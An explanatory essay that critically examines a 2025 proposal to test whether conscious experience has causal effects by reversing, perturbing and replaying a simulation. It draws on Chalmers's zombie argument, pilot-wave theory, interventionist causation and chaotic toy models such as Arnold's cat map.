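# Reversing, perturbing and replaying a simulation to test whether consciousness has a causal role

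## Why reports of experience raise a causal question

A report of experience is a physical output, such as speech or writing, that describes what a system is itself experiencing. For example, a person might look at a ripe tomato and say "I see red." The words are sound waves, and physiology can explain how they were produced. Light reaches the retina, signals pass through the visual parts of the brain to the parts that control speech, and muscles in the chest, throat and tongue contract. Nobody can yet fill in every step. The speaker, however, would say they spoke because of how the color looked to them.

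Philosophers have long disagreed about how these two accounts fit together, and in particular about whether the look of red causes anything itself. *On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia* (Brownstein, 2025) proposes to test this by running a simulated system backward from the moment of its report, slightly changing the starting state, and running it forward again to see whether the report recurs. The proposal relies on a minority interpretation of quantum mechanics.

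### Taking the experience away

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how pain feels. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) gives a long, informal catalogue of them that includes colours, musical chords, itches, the taste of peppermint, and the faint difference between thinking of a lion and thinking of the Eiffel Tower. He argues that someone could know everything about how a brain sorts wavelengths of light and still ask why the sorting feels like anything, or why red looks the way it does rather than the way blue does.

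A sentence about colour can describe an object or report a quale. "That's red!", said of a tomato, describes the tomato, while "I'm having a red sensation now" describes the experience. Chalmers distinguishes the two because he finds nothing very troubling in a purely physical explanation of remarks about tomatoes, but he does find such an explanation troubling for remarks about the experience. "I see red" can be used either way, and the causal question concerns its use to describe the experience.

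Philosophers try to isolate what the experience contributes by imagining it removed while everything else stays the same. A philosophical zombie is an imagined physical duplicate of a person that behaves identically but has no experience. When the zombie faces the same tomato, the same signals run through its brain and it says "I see red" in the same tone of voice, but it doesn't experience red. Sepetyi (2021) traces the idea to a 1974 argument by Robert Kirk and credits Chalmers with making it famous.

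Hardly anyone believes that zombies exist, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on them. Chalmers thinks that any real duplicate of himself would be conscious. He claims only that the description of a duplicate without consciousness contains no contradiction, just as "a mile-high unicycle" contains none even if no such unicycle ever exists. If zombies are possible in this logical sense, the physical facts alone do not guarantee experience, and experience is something beyond them.

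Critics mostly attack the step from "conceivable" to "possible". People can apparently conceive of water that is not H2O, yet on the usual view water could not have been anything else. Chalmers uses a reply from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who thinks they are imagining water without H2O is really imagining some other substance that looks and behaves like water, and is misdescribing it. This explanation doesn't work for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. A critic can still insist that the zombie story contains a hidden contradiction, but Chalmers answers that the critic must then give some idea of where it is.

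### What caused the words

Causal closure is the claim that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. In the tomato case, it implies that some earlier physical state of the speaker and the surroundings was enough by itself to produce the words. Chalmers accepts closure, with a small allowance for quantum randomness. Most of the disagreement about reports is over how to respond to this claim.

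Physicalists hold that experience is physical. The best-known version is the identity thesis of the philosophers Ullin Place and J. J. C. Smart, on which a pain is a certain kind of brain event (the stock example is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre). On this view, the experience of red caused the words in the ordinary way, since it was one of the brain events in the chain. Closure still holds, and zombies are impossible because a duplicate with all the same brain events has all the same experiences.

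Epiphenomenalists hold that physical events cause experiences, but that experiences have no physical effects. On this view, when someone reports seeing red, one brain process causes both the look of red and, through nerves and muscles, the words. The look of red plays no part in producing the words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a wince, which is caused by a neural process that also produces pain as a by-product. Thomas Huxley, who defended the view in 1874, compared the mind to a locomotive's steam whistle, which contributes nothing to the work of the engine. William James rejected the view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999), he likened the epiphenomenalist's mental events to a shadow that has no effect on the traveller's steps.

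Interactionists hold that non-physical experience changes what happens physically. On this view, closure is false, and the brain state before the report was not sufficient to produce the words because the look of red also had to contribute. This fits the speaker's own account best, but interactionists have to identify where in physics experience could have an effect. The neuroscientist John Eccles looked in quantum mechanics, where the standard theory gives only probabilities for certain microscopic events. If a non-physical mind determined the outcomes of some of those events, nonlinear processes in the brain might amplify the tiny differences into different behaviour.

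Chalmers doubts that minds settle the outcomes of microscopic quantum events, for reasons that bear directly on Brownstein's later proposal. Standard quantum mechanics treats these outcomes as random, so if minds were settling them, someone should in principle be able to detect a pattern. The mind's choices would also have to lead to remarks like "I am seeing red now" where chance would not. He adds that one could check this, again in principle, by simulating a brain with truly random processes in place of the supposed choices. He expects the simulated brain to behave about as well as the real one, and calls the opposite view a bet at long odds. He did not run such a simulation, so this is only a prediction.

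Chalmers also has a more abstract objection. Even if Eccles is right that non-physical units, which he calls "psychons", push the brain's particles around, we can describe all the pushing without mentioning that psychons feel like anything. We can therefore imagine psychons that push in the same way and feel nothing. Interactionists may reply that a psychon consists of nothing but its felt quality. Chalmers answers that even then, only its relations to other things, meaning its pattern of pushes, help explain behaviour. If he is right, denying that the physical world is causally closed helps interactionists less than they hope.

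Chalmers's own view falls between these positions. He takes experience to be non-physical and the physical world to be closed, which sounds like epiphenomenalism, and he grants that it is "to a first approximation". But he is drawn to an idea of Bertrand Russell's. Physics describes how particles affect one another but not what they are in themselves, and experience, or some simpler ingredient of it, may be part of that intrinsic nature. Experience would then have a causal role, in a sense, while every physical event would still happen as physics describes.

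### The paradox of phenomenal judgment

Whatever one makes of these options, reports of experience put a special strain on anyone who accepts both closure and the zombie argument. Chalmers calls the difficulty the paradox of phenomenal judgment, and gets it from four claims, each of which he thinks is probably true:

1. The physical world is causally closed.
2. Judgments about consciousness are fixed by the physical facts. (He uses "judgment" narrowly, for whatever state disposes a person to say such things, so a zombie makes them too.)
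3. Consciousness does not follow from the physical facts in that way.
4. We know that we are conscious.

Given closure, and given that the judgments are physical, there is a complete physical explanation of why the speaker said "I see red". If consciousness does not follow from the physical facts, that explanation neither includes the experience nor implies that there was one. The experience then seems irrelevant to the sentence that describes it, and it is hard to see how the sentence could express knowledge.

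Chalmers makes the point with his own zombie twin, who writes chapter after chapter on the mysteries of consciousness, professes a love of deep greens and purples, and argues with zombie materialists, who are correct about their world. The twin's typing has a physical explanation, and since the same physical processes occur in Chalmers, that explanation also applies to his typing.

Explaining how a person walks around a room without mentioning their visual experience may seem odd, but one can get used to it. Such an explanation is harder to accept for the person's belief that they have experiences. When people correctly judge that there is water in a glass, the water is normally part of why they judge it. If a belief can be fully explained without mentioning its object, as may be true of belief in UFOs, that usually counts against the belief. Yet hardly anyone is prepared to doubt that they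 have experiences, even if that belief can be explained in this way.

A physicist can explain a boiling kettle in terms of molecules alone, and nobody concludes that temperature is irrelevant to boiling. The motions of the molecules determine the temperature, so the explanation already includes it under another description. If zombies are possible, neurons do not determine experience in this way, and the comparison between experience and temperature fails. Physicalists say that neurons do determine experience, which amounts to rejecting the third claim. Eliminativists, who deny that consciousness exists, reject the fourth. Chalmers keeps all four claims and tries to show that the combination is acceptable.

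The physicist Avshalom Elitzur argued that the mere existence of claims about consciousness shows that the known laws of physics are incomplete. Brownstein reasons similarly. People answer questions about their qualia in speech and writing. Brownstein asks how sound and ink could carry information about qualia if qualia had no effect on matter, and concludes that qualia must affect matter.

The strength of this argument depends on whether we should expect physical processing to produce such talk anyway, and Chalmers gives some reason to think we should. He imagines an artificial agent that perceives its surroundings and can reflect on what it perceives. If someone asked how it knows there is a red tricycle in front of it, the agent probably would not list which of its sensors were active, because an efficient design would give it no access to that detail. It would more likely answer that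 it just sees the tricycle, and that the tricycle just looks red. With enough capacity for reflection, it might begin to wonder why red looks the way it does. Chalmers admits that this is speculation. But if this is roughly right, the agent's design explains its talk whether or not it has any experience, and Brownstein's question about the ink can be answered without supposing that qualia act on matter.

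### Exact starts and the quantum wave

Tracing a report back to its origins requires some physics, including the concept of a microstate, which is a system's complete physical state at one moment. In classical physics, the microstate of a box of gas is the position and velocity of every molecule. A description such as "warm, at normal pressure" fits an enormous number of different microstates.

Laws are deterministic if the present microstate fixes every later one. They are reversible if, in addition, each later state comes from exactly one earlier state, so that one can trace a run back. A rule that rounds every number to the nearest ten is deterministic, since 47 always becomes 50, but it isn't reversible, since 50 could have come from 46 or 52. A rule that adds three is reversible, because subtracting three recovers the original number.

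Brownstein's example is a game of billiards in which the opening shot happens to pocket every ball. Running the equations of motion backwards from that final state gives a particular position and velocity for the cue ball. Those values look unremarkable, but run forwards they produce the lucky shot again. Brownstein describes the final outcome as coiled up in the start like a spring. Reversible laws never merge two histories into one, so whatever distinguishes two end states must also distinguish their starting states. On a real table, friction turns motion into heat, so an exact reversal would need the microstate of the cloth and the air as well as the balls. In many systems, a tiny difference between two starting microstates grows until the two runs look nothing alike, which physicists call sensitivity to initial conditions.

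Quantum mechanics complicates the idea of an exact start. The theory describes a system by a wavefunction, which assigns a complex number, called an amplitude, to each possible arrangement of the system's particles. Between measurements the wavefunction changes according to Schrödinger's equation, which is deterministic and reversible. But amplitudes are not probabilities. To get a probability one applies the Born rule, named after the physicist Max Born:

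probability = |amplitude|²

If two outcomes have amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8, they occur 36% and 64% of the time. In the textbook version of the theory, a measurement makes the wavefunction collapse at random onto one outcome, with these probabilities. The earlier wavefunction can't be recovered from the result, because many different wavefunctions could have led to it. Schrödinger was unhappy that the wave doesn't match what people observe. The wave of a particle that leaves a radioactive atom spreads over an entire surrounding screen, but the screen lights up at one spot.

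Pilot-wave theory fills this gap by adding particles that always have definite positions. Louis de Broglie found the theory in 1927 and soon gave it up; David Bohm rediscovered it in 1952. The wavefunction still obeys Schrödinger's equation and never collapses. A further law, the guiding equation, gives each particle a velocity that depends on the wavefunction and the current positions of all the particles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohmian Mechanics*, when a particle passes through a plate with two slits, its starting position and the wavefunction determine which slit it goes through and where it lands.

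This is why Brownstein can speak of tracing particles back to an exact start. Given the wavefunction and the positions of all the particles at the moment of the report, Schrödinger's equation can be used to run the wave backwards and the guiding equation to run the particles backwards. Only one path leads through any given arrangement at a given time, so the trace ends at one definite set of starting positions. Because one particle's velocity can depend on the position of another far away, the trace must include whatever shares a wavefunction with the brain in a way that affects its particles. The theory's equations imply an exact start, but nobody could make all the measurements needed to calculate it for a living person.

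Pilot-wave theory keeps the Born rule, but its probabilities now reflect ignorance of where the particles began, rather than chance at the moment of measurement. If the starting positions follow the Born-rule pattern, the guiding equation preserves that pattern at all later times, and the theory reproduces the statistics of ordinary nonrelativistic quantum mechanics. Those statistics therefore give no reason to prefer pilot-wave theory to the textbook version. Its supporters recommend it for its clarity. Goldstein, Tumulka and Zanghì (2009), in *Bohmian Trajectories as the Foundation of Quantum Mechanics*, argue that particle paths make quantum mechanics as understandable as classical mechanics.

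In Brownstein's account, the wavefunction never collapses, so it comes to contain many branches, each describing a different course of events, and the particles occupy only one of them. In a companion preprint, *On the Distinction Between Beables and Qualia*, Brownstein (2025) attaches qualia to the particles rather than the branches, arguing that an experience that moved among branches without regard to their amplitudes would soon encounter absurdities, such as a die landing on the same number thirty times in a row. In the main preprint, Brownstein suggests that qualia also steer the particles into one branch rather than another, without affecting the wavefunction.

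In standard pilot-wave theory, however, the guiding equation and the particles' starting positions already determine which branch the particles will follow, so qualia can alter their route only if the equation is incomplete. Brownstein accepts a consequence of this sort and writes that the Born rule might not be strictly correct.

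## The proposal: run it back, disturb the start, run it again

If qualia steer particles, the known equations of physics leave something out, and so does any simulation built on them. Brownstein's test is an attempt to catch the omission. It takes a system that has just described its own experience and goes through five steps:

1. Record the system's complete microstate at the moment of the report.
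2. Simulate the system backwards from that state, under reversible laws, to some earlier time. The result is one exact initial microstate.
3. Change the initial microstate slightly, at random.
4. Run the simulation forward again from the changed state.
5. See whether the system still reports experiences.

According to Brownstein, if the reports vanish, they were probably genuine, meaning that experience helped to produce them the first time. If the same statements return, he concludes that the computer that made them was probably not conscious. The second conclusion is about a computer, but he offers the method as a test for consciousness in general.

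Under this rule, a speaker who repeats the same story after a disturbance becomes less credible. Brownstein thinks that a mechanism which produces the same words whatever its fine details are doing doesn't need experience to produce them. For the same reason, he suggests that computer circuits may never be conscious.

Brownstein posted the preprint under quantum physics on 11 February 2025. He wrote it alone and without funding, and it cites five works. As of October 2026, it had not been revised and had no listed journal publication and no known replies or citations. The philosophers and physicists whose work bears on the test were writing about causation, zombies or pilot-wave theory, not about his proposal.

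### How qualia end up in the starting state

The reasoning behind the verdicts starts from the conservation of information and goes roughly like this:

1. Under reversible laws, whatever one could learn from the final microstate was already present, in some form, in the initial one.
2. Reports of experience carry information about qualia.
3. If a simulation leaves qualia out, they cannot supply this information along the way.
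4. The information must then sit in the initial microstate, in an arrangement so particular that it later unfolds into the right words.
5. A small random disturbance erases the arrangement, and the reports disappear with it.

Brownstein calls such a delicate initial microstate fine-tuned. It is like his example of the lucky billiard shot, where pocketing every ball corresponds to making the report. If someone nudges the cue ball and plays the shot again, some balls will almost certainly stay on the table.

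A toy example (not one of Brownstein's) shows how the effect of an experience could end up in the calculated starting state. Suppose a quantity *x* doubles every second, and an experience adds 1 to it during the first second. If *x* starts at 0, it is 1 after one second and 512 after ten. The system outputs "I see red" whenever *x* finishes within 5 of 512. Someone who knows about the doubling but not the experience runs the system backwards by halving 512 ten times, and gets a starting value of 0.5 instead of 0. The extra 0.5 comes from the experience, but they have mistaken it for part of the initial state.

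Brownstein uses the same idea against zombies. A zombie has no experience to help it, so whatever experience contributed in the real person must come from the way the zombie's particles were arranged beforehand. He concludes that zombies are statistically unlikely, though he doesn't call them impossible. *Are Zombies Logically Possible?* makes the related point that the bare definition of a zombie implies nothing directly about how it will move. To get the familiar behaviour, one has to add assumptions, including causal closure and suitable initial conditions. Most discussions of zombies take the initial conditions for granted, but Brownstein asks how special they would have to be.

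He also thinks this weakens the case for epiphenomenalism. He believes the main evidence for that view is that physical evolution appears causally closed. But one can always find a closed physical history leading to a given report by working backwards from the report, and he thinks defenders of closure have overlooked how finely tuned that history may be.

An epiphenomenalist, for whom the brain causes both the experience and the report, has a fairly simple answer to the fourth step, however. The initial microstate fixes what the brain will later do, and what the brain does fixes the experience, so the initial microstate carries information about the experience automatically. In the notation of information theory, write *I*(*Q*; *X*) for how much one learns about the qualia *Q* by knowing the microstate *X*. Reversible laws guarantee that

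*I*(*Q*; *X*₀) = *I*(*Q*; *X*_T)

where *X*₀ is the state at the start and *X*_T the state at the time of the report. This equation holds whether qualia cause the report, accompany it, or are identical with part of the brain process. Conservation of information alone therefore gives no reason to think that the match between words and experience needs a lucky start.

Brownstein's companion preprint makes the fourth step even harder to defend. In it, he suggests that qualia have no structure of their own and inherit the properties of whatever they attach to, which in his account is the particles. If so, a report that carries information about the particles already carries whatever information there is about the qualia. To defend the step, he would need qualia to have some feature that the particles lack, which the preprint seems to rule out.

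Pilot-wave theory gives no reason to add the extra influence either. Allori and Bricmont (2025), in *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory*, point out that the theory reproduces quantum phenomena without mentioning consciousness. A pilot-wave theorist can treat the wavefunction as if it had collapsed, as it does in the textbook theory, because one part of it contains everything needed to predict what happens next. So Brownstein's reason for adding qualia has to come from the reports themselves.

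### Post-selection

Post-selecting means keeping only the runs that end in a chosen way. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin ten times, repeats this thousands of times, and keeps only the sequences that come out all heads. A person who saw only those sequences would think the coin had two heads, although the pattern comes from the selection.

Brownstein contrasts post-selected evolution with free evolution, in which one picks a starting state without regard to the outcome and lets it evolve under the laws of physics. He thinks the usual zombie story depends on post-selection. The story takes the physical history of a real person, including their reports of experience, and subtracts the experience. The history was chosen because it already contained the reports, so the zombie is bound to make them. Brownstein expects that a world without qualia usually would not produce such talk if it evolved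 freely from an ordinary start.

Running the simulation backwards from its report gives a post-selected starting microstate, meaning one chosen only because it leads to that report. Randomly disturbing this microstate partly undoes the selection. If the selection was needed to produce the report, the report should disappear when the simulation runs forward again.

This is a sensible way to look for dependence on selection, but it can easily flag results that need no special explanation. Any particular sequence of ten coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 1,024, including a nondescript one such as heads, tails, tails, heads, heads, tails, heads, tails, tails, tails. An experimenter who post-selects on that sequence and then tosses again will almost never get it again, and nobody would look for a hidden cause. Ten heads is more suspicious because people had a reason to single it out beforehand,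 and because a two-headed coin would make it certain. A lost report is similar evidence only if someone specified the report independently of the run and a causal role for experience would make that report much more likely. "Some statement about how things feel" might meet the first condition, but the exact wording of a sentence copied from the end of the run does not.

### An exact start need not be a delicate one

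The fifth step of the argument needs more than reversibility. Under reversible laws, each final microstate has exactly one origin, but reversibility alone doesn't determine where nearby starting states lead. A marble dropped into a bowl comes to rest at the bottom from almost any starting point, so disturbing the start rarely changes where it ends up. Yet the complete microstate of marble, bowl and air is as traceable as that of the billiard table, because the details of the drop survive in tiny motions of the molecules.

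How well the same information survives random changes depends on how it is stored. One way to store a yes-or-no answer in 1,001 binary digits is to set every digit to 1 for yes or 0 for no, then read the answer by majority vote. Another is to choose the first 1,000 digits at random and set the last one so that the number of 1s is even for yes and odd for no. If each digit then has a 1% chance of flipping, about ten will change. The majority vote will still give the right answer, but checking whether the number of 1s is even or odd will give the right answer only about half the time.

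Whether the report "I see red" survives a small disturbance depends on how the brain produces it. The report may well survive if a large population of neurons carries the relevant signal, but it may be lost if it depends on one microscopic event that later processes amplify. The premise that information is conserved doesn't imply either outcome, and we couldn't infer from either one whether an experience accompanies the neural activity.

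### Writing the test down

Brownstein describes his test in words, and a few symbols make it easier to see what an experimenter would have to decide. Let *x*₀ be the initial microstate found by running the system backwards from its report over a time *T*. Let φ_T be the rule that carries an initial state forward over that same time. Let *d* be a random disturbance of size at most *e*, and let *R* be the set of final states that count as containing the report. The survival rate is then

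*S*(*e*, *T*) = the probability that φ_T(*x*₀ + *d*) is in *R*

A survival rate of 1 means the report returns in every replay, and 0 means it never does. Brownstein doesn't define a survival rate, but his two verdicts correspond roughly to these extremes.

In the toy example the ten doublings magnify any change to the start by 1,024. The report requires a finish within 5 of 512, so the disturbance must be smaller than about 0.0049. If the experimenter draws it evenly from the range between −*e* and +*e*, the survival rates are as follows:

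| Length of run | Size of disturbance | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.001 | 100% |
| 10 seconds | 0.01 | 49% |
| 10 seconds | 0.1 | 5% |
| 20 seconds | 0.001 | 0.5% |

(The criterion for the 20-second run is again a finish within 5 of the original value.) The system is the same in every row, and experience gives it the same nudge in its first second. But by Brownstein's rule, the first row would imply that the system is probably not conscious, and the third and fourth rows would imply that its report is probably genuine.

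The same thing can happen in systems other than doubling. Suppose that *R* allows some leeway, so that the words still count if the speaker's pitch is a little different, and that the evolution is continuous around *x*₀, so that small enough changes at the start make only small changes at the end. Then for any fixed *T*, the report will return every time if the disturbance is small enough. A disturbance that scrambles the whole brain, however, will prevent anyone from giving the report. Brownstein doesn't specify the size of the disturbance, so without a further rule an experimenter could often get either verdict by adjusting *e*.

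One natural choice would be a disturbance the size of ordinary thermal jostling. A living brain constantly receives that much from its surroundings, so a report that did not survive it would need explaining. In pilot-wave theory, one could make a more drastic change by keeping the starting wavefunction but replacing the reconstructed particle positions with new ones drawn according to the Born rule. Because the guiding equation preserves the Born distribution, the survival rate would then equal the probability that ordinary quantum mechanics gives to the report, starting from that wavefunction.

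Put this way, Brownstein's expectation is quite a strong claim. He would have to hold that, under ordinary quantum mechanics, a waking person who is looking at a tomato and has just been asked about it is unlikely to say anything about how it looks. Chalmers's bet about a simulated brain concerned nearly the same question, and Brownstein would be taking the side Chalmers thought very unlikely to win. Watching real people talk cannot settle the bet, because Brownstein can say that their qualia are affecting what they do and that the Born rule is not strictly correct for them. Somebody would have to calculate what the brain does without qualia.

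In pilot-wave theory, changing only the particles leaves the wavefunction's evolution unchanged, because the particles do not act back on it. Any branch in which the brain produces the report "I see red" therefore still exists, but the particles end up in a different branch. *Solving the measurement problem*, a 2004 paper critical of pilot-wave theory, objects that if a part of the wavefunction occupied by particles can support consciousness, it is mysterious why an otherwise similar empty part cannot. Anyone persuaded by this objection will doubt that the experience is gone just because the report is missing from the particles' branch. Brownstein attaches qualia to the particles, so he can resist the objection, but he has to defend that attachment before he can interpret the test.

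The number of replays also matters, and Brownstein doesn't specify one. If the report fails to return in a single disturbed replay, its true survival rate could still be as high as 95% at the usual level of statistical confidence. After 20 replays with no return, the upper limit would be about 14%, and after 100 it would be about 3%.

He specifies no control either. At a minimum, an experimenter should replay the run without the disturbance, because a simulation that rounds its numbers may fail to reproduce the original run, and a report lost to rounding would look like one lost to the disturbance. The experimenter should also check what happens to statements that have nothing to do with experience. If "seven times eight is fifty-six" disappears from the replays as readily as "I see red", the disturbance has disrupted speech in general, not just reports of experience.

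### Results that fit neither verdict

Suppose that after the disturbance the speaker looks at the same tomato and says "It looks more orange to me today", or complains of a sore back. The speaker still reports experiences but doesn't repeat the original statement. Brownstein's rule doesn't cover this outcome, which may be the most likely one for any system that can talk about more than one thing.

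One could extend the rule by deciding what belongs in *R*. If only the original words count, the sore back is a lost report, and nearly every talkative system with some sensitivity to detail will pass as conscious. If any statement about experience counts, the sore back is a surviving report, but ordinary people may fail, because a person asked how they feel will still say something about their experience under many small disturbances.

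The broader criterion is closer to Brownstein's original question about sound and ink, which concerns why people are disposed to talk about experience at all. That disposition lasts for decades, through sleep, fever and caffeine, so it would be surprising if it depended on the exact positions of a few particles a moment earlier. A person's particular choice of words might depend on those positions, but so might the choice between "sofa" and "couch", and nobody thinks that this sensitivity has anything to do with consciousness.

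Brownstein also says that amplification of microscopic differences is only a necessary condition for consciousness, which fits poorly with his first verdict. By this standard, a system that fails the condition is not conscious, but a system that meets it may not be conscious either. The test could therefore show that a computer is not conscious, if the premises hold, but it could not show that a report was probably genuine.

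To judge how likely it is that a system that loses its reports is conscious, one also needs to know how often systems without experience lose theirs. Suppose that half of the systems tested are conscious and that all the conscious ones lose their reports. If 5% of the others also lose theirs, a system that has lost its reports has a 95% probability of being conscious. If half of the others lose theirs, the probability is 67%. If 95% of them do, it is 51%, and the experimenter has learned almost nothing from the test. Brownstein doesn't estimate the share of non-conscious systems that would lose their reports. His own billiard table example suggests that it may not be small, since a nudge ruins the shot even though nobody thinks the table is conscious.

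The negative verdict has a firmer logical basis, but it holds only if every genuine report depends on an amplified microscopic difference, which many physicalists would deny. If the experience of red is a pattern of activity across many neurons, it can cause a report even when microscopic details change. The return of the report would then not be evidence for or against the experience having caused it.

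### Nobody changes the experience

Even if Brownstein settled the size of the disturbance, the number of replays and the meaning of a report, the test would have another problem. The philosopher James Woodward is a leading defender of the interventionist account of causation, on which one thing causes another if changing the first, in the right way, would change the second. Woodward doesn't discuss Brownstein, but on his account, an experimenter trying to find out whether experience has effects would want to change the experience, and Brownstein's test changes the microstate instead.

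According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, intervening on *X* "in the right way" to learn whether *X* causes *Y* means meeting four requirements. The intervention must take complete control of *X*. It must not affect *Y* except through *X*. It must not share a cause with *Y* that affects *Y* by a route that bypasses *X*. And it must leave the other causes of *Y* unchanged. A drug trial without a placebo breaks the second requirement, because being given the drug may help patients by raising their hopes even if the drug itself does nothing.

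Brownstein's disturbance also violates this requirement if experience is *X* and the report is *Y*. The altered particles can change the report through nerves and muscles, whether or not they also change the experience. The disturbance violates the fourth requirement too, because a random change to the whole microstate affects memory, attention, and control of the tongue.

For the epiphenomenalist, a brain process causes both an experience and the report of it, just as a fall in air pressure both lowers a barometer's reading and brings on a storm. The reading predicts the storm without causing it, which one can check by moving the dial by hand and seeing that the weather doesn't change. Disturbing the atmosphere instead will sometimes prevent the storm and change the reading too, but this doesn't show that the reading helps cause the storm. Likewise, if someone disturbs the brain process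 and the report vanishes, that is what the epiphenomenalist should expect.

The Encyclopedia entry also contains a pair of equations that, with a suitable reading of the letters, shows why more data of the same kind wouldn't help. Let *X* be the colour of the light reaching the eye, *Y* the strength of the experience, and *Z* some measure of the report. *U* and *V* stand for all the other influences on *Y* and *Z*, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed numbers:

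*Y* = *aX* + *U*

*Z* = *bX* + *cY* + *V*

Here experience affects the report as long as *c* isn't zero. Substitute the first equation into the second, and experience drops out:

*Z* = (*b* + *ac*)*X* + (*cU* + *V*)

This version fits every observation of *X*, *Y* and *Z* equally well. Experience's contribution is now split between the coefficient of *X* and the leftover term *cU* + *V*. The two versions differ only in what would happen if someone set *Y* directly. Perturbing the leftover term changes the report in both versions, and would do so even if *c* were zero, because the term would still include *V*.

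A physicalist can try to answer the objection by denying that experience and microstate can be varied separately. If an experience depends entirely on the state of the brain, no one can change the experience without changing the brain. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, argues that we shouldn't require an intervention to do so, because that requirement would imply that every higher-level property is causally inert. An intervention on a higher-level variable also changes the lower-level state that realises it. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, similarly argues that the case against higher-level causes often rests on mistakes about what to hold fixed.

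On this approach, some changes to the brain would count as changes to the experience, but the experimenter would have to know which ones. Replacing the pattern of activity that goes with seeing red with the one that goes with seeing green might qualify, but a random jolt to every particle before the experience begins does not. Brownstein has a further reason not to take this approach, because he wants qualia to contribute something that the known physical laws leave out.

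He could base a better reply on his own argument. The simulation omits qualia, so running it backwards puts their influence into the initial microstate, just as the nudge in the toy example became a starting value of 0.5. Disturbing the microstate would then indirectly disturb what the qualia did. Causal modellers do something similar when they combine the effects of all omitted variables into a single error term, such as *U* or *V* above.

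The problem is that an error term combines every influence. The reconstructed microstate would include any influence of qualia along with the speaker's memories, blood chemistry, and the positions of irrelevant molecules, and the disturbance affects all of these together. A second toy system, which never has an experience, actually starts at 0.5. It also reaches 512 after ten seconds and says "I see red". Running it backwards gives 0.5, and its survival rates match the first system's in every row of the table.

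The same holds outside the toy model. The survival rate depends on the final microstate, the laws in the simulation, and the experimenter's choices of *e*, *T* and *R*. A person and their zombie twin have the same final microstate by definition, so the test must give the same result for both. Brownstein can answer that the twin would have needed an extraordinarily lucky start, so we should bet against it. This is reasonable if most real systems start near 0 and almost none start near 0.5. But the evidence for experience then comes from knowing where systems usually start, and the replays cannot show this because they all begin from the reconstructed state.

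If qualia do affect how particles move, a more direct experiment would be to record the system's actual state both before the report and at the report, then run the simulation forward from the earlier state without disturbing it. In the toy example, the experimenter would start the simulation at 0, get 0 after ten seconds instead of 512, and know that something was missing from the equations. Nobody could measure a brain precisely enough to do this. Even with perfect measurements, the missing influence might be an ordinary physical one, such as a stray magnetic field or a draught.

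## Billiards, gases and a chaotic map: systems with no mind

Nobody thinks a billiard table has experiences, so a good test for consciousness should not find any there. The table also shows how small disturbances grow. If a player aims the cue ball slightly off line at a second ball, it arrives a little to one side, and because both balls are round, the second ball leaves with a larger error in direction. The collision multiplies the error by roughly the distance between the balls divided by the width of a ball, which is about eight for balls half a metre apart and 5.7 centimetres wide. If each ball then hits another at a similar distance, five collisions turn an error of a thousandth of a degree into one of about 30 degrees.

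### How long a prediction lasts

Growth by a fixed factor in each period is exponential, and physicists measure its rate with the Lyapunov exponent, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Start two copies of a system a tiny distance δ₀ apart, and let δ(*t*) be the distance between them after a time *t*. In a chaotic system, for a while,

δ(*t*) ≈ δ₀ exp(λ*t*)

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent and is greater than zero. In the strict definition, λ is the value that (1/*t*) ln(δ(*t*)/δ₀) approaches when one first lets δ₀ shrink to nothing and then lets *t* grow without limit. The order matters because two balls can never be further apart than the length of the table, so for any fixed δ₀ the growth has to stop.

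Suppose a prediction is useless once the error reaches some size *L*. Setting δ₀ exp(λ*t*) equal to *L* and solving for the time gives

*t* = (1/λ) ln(*L*/δ₀)

Better measurement therefore helps little. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller adds only about 6.9/λ to the time. On the billiard table, where λ is about 2.1 per collision, a player who aims a thousand times more accurately controls about three more collisions.

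### A program that sees red

A small program can show the same behaviour without the complications of felt and chalk. Its microstate is a point in a square, with coordinates *x* and *y* between 0 and 1. At each step the point moves according to

*x*′ = 2*x* + *y* (mod 1)

*y*′ = *x* + *y* (mod 1)

where "mod 1" means keeping only the part after the decimal point. Mathematicians call this Arnold's cat map, because Vladimir Arnold illustrated it by scrambling a drawing of a cat. One can undo a step with

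*x* = *x*′ − *y*′ (mod 1)

*y* = 2*y*′ − *x*′ (mod 1)

Dividing the square into a grid of 10¹² by 10¹² cells, each labelled with whole numbers, avoids rounding. The map moves the point from cell to cell by adding whole numbers, so running it backwards recovers every earlier cell exactly. When the run ends, the program prints "I see red" if *x* is below 1/2 and "I see blue" otherwise.

A small error (*u*, *v*) in the position becomes (2*u* + *v*, *u* + *v*) after one step. If *u* is 1.618 times *v*, both parts grow by a factor of 2.618 each step. Almost any other error soon approaches the same ratio, so the Lyapunov exponent is ln 2.618, or about 0.96 per step.

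This program can go through Brownstein's five steps. For example, a run might end at *x* = 0.314159265359, *y* = 0.271828182846, with the program printing "I see red". Ten steps earlier, the point was at *x* = 0.582231512789, *y* = 0.143859278681. Moving that earlier point up 400 cells in *x* and 700 in *y* changes nothing before the ninth decimal place. Ten steps forward from the disturbed point, *x* is 0.314168379259. The error has grown to about nine million cells, but that is still a tiny part of the square, and the program prints "I see red" again.

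In a longer test, the map is run back forty steps from the same ending, *y* is again moved up by 700 cells, and the map is run forward. This time *x* ends at about 0.107, far from its original value, though the program happens to print "I see red". If *y* is moved up by 701 cells instead, *x* ends at about 0.836, so the program prints "I see blue".

The table gives survival rates for random shifts of up to 1,000 cells in each coordinate, averaged over all the places where a run could end.

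| Steps in the run | The same colour returns | Some colour returns |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.999% | 100% |
| 15 | 99.8% | 100% |
| 20 | 81% | 100% |
| 25 | 50% | 100% |
| 40 | 50% | 100% |

A shift of 1,000 cells is a billionth of the width of the square, so the formula for prediction time gives a limit of about 21 steps, which is where the colour becomes unreliable. Exactly half of all starting cells lead to red, however long the run. For a ten-step run, these cells form diagonal stripes about 46 million cells wide, so a small shift usually stays inside one stripe. For a forty-step run, the stripes would have to be much narrower than a cell, so the colours that neighbouring starting cells lead to are practically unrelated.

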